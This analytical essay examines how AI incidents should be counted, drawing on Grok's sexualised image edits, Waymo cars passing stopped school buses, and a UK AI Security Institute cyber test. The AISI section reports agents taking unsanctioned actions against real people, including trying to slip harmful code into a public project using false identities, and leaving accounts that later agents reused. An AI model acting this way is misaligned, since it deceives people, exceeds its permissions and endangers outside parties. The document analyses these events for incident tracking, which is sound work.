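Elon Musk's company xAI developed Grok, which works inside his social network, X. Newswav reports that on 29 December 2025 X gave users a feature that could alter real photographs, including by removing people's clothes. The company limited the feature to paying users on 9 January. Three days later the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation. On 15 January Ofcom noted X's statement that new measures prevented the Grok account from being used to create intimate images of people.

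The best-known estimate comes from a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classified a sample of 20,000 images with the help of AI and found that 12,995 were sexualised. Applying that share to all 4.6 million images Grok made over the eleven-day period gives about three million sexualised images, an average of about 190 a minute.

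If Grok made images at a steady three a second, a gap of even ten seconds would almost never occur. Sorting by time therefore gives one incident for any threshold an editor might plausibly choose, and would do the same if Grok had made a hundredth as many images.

However, three million is not the number of harm events. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group did not look at users' prompts, so its estimate includes images made entirely from text as well as altered photographs of real people. It also includes pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. This broad definition may be why the average of 11,400 an hour is well above the peak of 6,700 that Gomez and colleagues gave for non-consensual deepfakes. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) calls all three million non-consensual,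 which the estimate can't support. The monitor also has a second entry for the same images and date, the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026), so its total includes the episode twice.

The editing feature is the obvious root cause, and if it is the cause, there was one incident. Confirming this would require evidence that such images were rare before 29 December. An AI Forensics study (described in Computer Weekly, 2026) found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of the images it examined from 25 December to 1 January, but it did not separate the days before 29 December from the rest. If the cause is instead each user's decision to undress somebody, there were as many incidents as users who did so.

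Sorting by victim gives one incident per person shown, whether a user altered that person's photograph once or a hundred times. This count is the most useful for deciding how many people need help or compensation. It is also the hardest to make, because the estimate counts images rather than people, and many victims may not know that an image of them exists.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

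Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading pupils and has its stop signals on. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the Austin Independent School District to Waymo, counts nineteen violations by Waymo's cars between the start of the school year in August and 20 November, an average of 1.5 a week. At that rate, the formula gives about one incident with a thirty-day threshold and about five with a seven-day threshold.

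The latest of the nineteen was on 14 November. Later violations with public dates were on 1 December, 19 December, 12 January, 14 January and 25 March. The gaps are 17, 18, 24, 2 and 70 days, so a thirty-day rule gives two incidents, the second containing only the March violation. But The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 25 tickets by 9 March, which leaves two without public dates. If both fell between 14 January and 9 March, they could join the two incidents into one or create a third.

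The school calendar also partly explains the long gaps. The 24 days before 12 January included the Christmas holiday, when few school buses run. The summer holiday lasts more than thirty days, so the rule would start a new incident every autumn even if nobody had changed the software.

Waymo traced one cause to a software release of 20 August, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could then wrongly determine that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive the car on to clear the way. Waymo linked twelve citations to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. At least seven of Austin's nineteen violations therefore had some other cause, or no cause that Waymo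 had established.

A violation on 12 January appears to have had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US transport accident investigators, says that the car stopped and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. The investigators haven't yet determined the probable cause, but the remote worker's error makes this violation different from the ones in which the software misjudged the situation by itself. Sorting by cause would separate it from those, even though it would be grouped with the violation of 14 January if sorted by time.

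Investigators group some of these events for practical reasons. The NTSB is examining all the similar violations in Austin in one investigation, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that it added the March violation. But NHTSA (2026) opened a separate investigation when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January, although the same generation of driving software was in control. Recalls are organized by defect. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes two that Waymo issued together in November 2026, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control.

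Sorting by victim gives no incidents, because none of the cars hit anyone while passing a bus. That count describes the case poorly, since one car drove past while a pupil was still in the road. The AI Incident Database accepts near harms, so its editors could record these violations, but they would find it hard to determine how many children each one endangered.

### One test, nineteen actions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, gave the AI agents access to the open internet, and switched off some of the usual safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took nineteen unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and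 used false identities to win approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI says the nineteen actions "were not separate incidents" because most belonged to one sustained line of activity. They took place between 25 and 28 July, so any threshold of four days or more would also count them as one incident. But AISI relies on the connection between the actions rather than their timing. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. If those later runs had taken place in September, the connection would have been just as strong, but a thirty-day rule would have counted them as a new incident.

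The connection is weaker for two of the actions, which came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while the other seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Because both models took the same test, one record suits someone designing safer tests, but someone comparing models would want two, along with the number of runs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. This is the only one of the three cases with an exact figure for exposure, although the runs weren't fully independent, because some agents used what others had left behind.

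People use "incident" loosely as a unit of counting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes "three incidents" in which its models gained unauthorised access to computer systems during other tests, and then describes AISI's as "an incident" made up of a series of actions. Two sentences later, it refers to "both incidents", which counts the first three as one. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* uses a term from criminology, "spree", which roughly fits AISI's view that this was a single event with several targets.

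In October, AISI published a follow-up post on why Mythos 5 had tried to attack a real software project. Researchers can also study such behaviour by rerunning the scenario with no access to outside systems or people. Such a replay is not another incident, even if the model does the same thing, because nobody is harmed or nearly harmed. It is better to treat replays as measurements of how often the behaviour occurs under given conditions. If every replay counted, the number of incidents would depend mainly on how often researchers repeated the scenario. A replay that accidentally reached a real person would be a new incident, because it would add a victim and show that the precautions had failed.

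iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour. If AISI had found a case from March, it would have counted as a separate incident under a thirty-day rule. An editor sorting by cause would first have had to decide whether the cause was open internet access, which AISI had long allowed in such tests, or something particular to the newer model.

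### What could count as the same offender

The murder categories apply to killings by the same person or group. The boundaries of an AI system are less obvious, and at least four things could count as the offender: a model, a version of it, a single running copy, or the company or agency that deploys it. In AISI's test, the nineteen actions came from ten copies, two models and one deployer.

Each copy of an AI system is the closest match to an individual person, but counting each copy as a separate offender is usually the least useful choice. More than 3,000 Waymo cars had the faulty software. If each car were a separate offender, nineteen violations by nineteen cars would be nineteen unrelated cases, and nobody would see a pattern. Unlike people, copies can also share exactly the same fault, so we learn little more from a second violation by the same car than from a violation by another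 car with the same software.

Grouping failures by software version is much better for finding causes. Waymo's recall covers software from the 20 August release up to, but not including, the 5 November release, which separates affected cars from repaired ones even while both were on the road. However, this grouping has the same drawback as a strict reading of the rule for variants, because a failure after a repair would never belong to the same series as the earlier ones.

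A model name lasts longer than a version and can link failures at different companies that use the same model. It is less helpful when the fault lies in something a company built around the model. The Grok images, for instance, depended on the model's ability to produce them, but also on an editing feature and the limits X placed on it.

The deployer is usually easy to identify and can switch the system off, but treating the deployer alone as the "offender" would put the incidents involving the school buses, the child in Santa Monica and the closed freeway lanes in one series. The most practical equivalent of "same offender" is probably one product from one deployer failing in one recognisable way. An outsider can usually establish all three, and none of them changes with an update.

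NHTSA did not choose a single stand-in when it investigated the school bus violations. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo to count multiple incidents involving the same vehicle separately, and to give the vehicle's identification number, the software version, the date and the place for each. It also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. With those details, NHTSA can group the violations by car, version or city and calculate a rate for each. The totals may include the same incident more than once, though, because NHTSA also told Waymo to count multiple reports of one incident separately. A single crash could therefore appear as a crash report, a field report and a consumer complaint.

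### What could count as cooling off

A fix, a withdrawal or a new version could substitute for a cooling-off period. Unlike a cooling-off period, each is a change that somebody made and could have dated, so an editor doesn't need to guess at a state of mind.

A new version is the weakest of the three. Companies update software often, and most updates have nothing to do with a particular fault. Some make matters worse, as Waymo's August release did. If every update ended an incident, a company could split a long failure into many small ones by updating more often.

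Withdrawing a system stops the harm but doesn't show whether the fault remains. The pharmacy's assistant failed again within three days of the dosing feature's return. No one is exposed to a system while it is switched off, so it makes more sense to leave those days out of the time gap than to count them as a pause in the failures.

Criminologists wanted the cooling-off period to mark a change in the offender between one harm and the next, and a fix comes closest to that. An editor could start a new incident at the first harm event after a company says it has finished a repair. The pharmacy's overdoses would then count as two incidents, whether the second group came after five days or fifty-four days.

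A fix doesn't always have a single date. Waymo installed its repair in stages between 5 and 17 November. The school district complained that five violations had occurred after Waymo's letter of 5 November, and concluded that the updates were not working as intended. The latest of those violations was on 14 November, so some or all of the five cars may not yet have had the repair. The company behind Grok restricted its editing feature on 9 January and again on 14 January. Images that paying users made between those dates belong to a second incident if the first restriction counts as a fix, and to the first incident if only the second restriction does. Engadget argues that the first restriction just turned the problem into a premium feature, which would favour the later date.

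The company usually decides what to call a fix, and it may prefer the description that makes its record look better. An editor can limit this by recording the company's claim and its date, without treating the claim as proof that the fault is gone.

### The best case for time gaps

The strongest practical argument for sorting failures by time gap is that dates are available long before causes. Cameras on Austin's buses recorded each violation as it happened. Waymo identified its software fault only in October, even with its own engineering data, and NHTSA was still trying to determine the causes of the later violations in November 2026. A city official with only a list of dates could have seen much earlier that the violations were continuing.

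Dates are most useful after a supposed fix. Waymo said that all the affected cars had the repair by 17 November 2025. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports that a Waymo car passed another stopped bus on 1 December, two weeks later. A rule that flags any similar failure after a completed fix would have flagged this one that day, even if nobody knew why the car had done it. NHTSA already had a broader investigation open, but it didn't formally question whether the repair was adequate until 6 November 2026, eleven months later.

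A fix may have made a failure less frequent even if the failure is flagged as a recurrence. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA identified came after the repair. But the faulty software had been in wide release for only about two months before the repair, and NHTSA's count may cover most of the following year, so more violations could have come after the repair even if they had become less frequent. In Austin, they seem to have become less frequent. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, the district would have issued about 23 tickets between 20 November and 9 March, but it issued about six. School holidays account for part of that drop, though probably not most of it.

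Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holiday, and not every violation leads to a citation. It is hard to judge the claim without knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met during those months.

A gap threshold can also help when a company announces no fix. If failures have been arriving at a steady rate λ, a pause much longer than usual suggests that something has changed. The chance that a gap exceeds τ falls to 1 per cent when λτ is about 4.6. For Austin's 1.5 violations a week, that is about three weeks. For a system that fails twice a year, it is more than two years, and for Grok at its January rate it would have been less than two seconds. A threshold based on a system's own failure rate therefore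 has a clear meaning that a fixed thirty-day threshold lacks.

Even then, some long pauses will be due to chance. In about one in six series of nineteen failures, at least one of the eighteen gaps would pass the 1 per cent test although nothing had changed. A person still has to find out what happened during the pause. With a three-week threshold, the violation on 12 January would have stood out because it came 24 days after the previous one. An investigator would have found that a school holiday explained the pause and that a remote worker had given a wrong answer, an error that Waymo's November repair was not designed to prevent.
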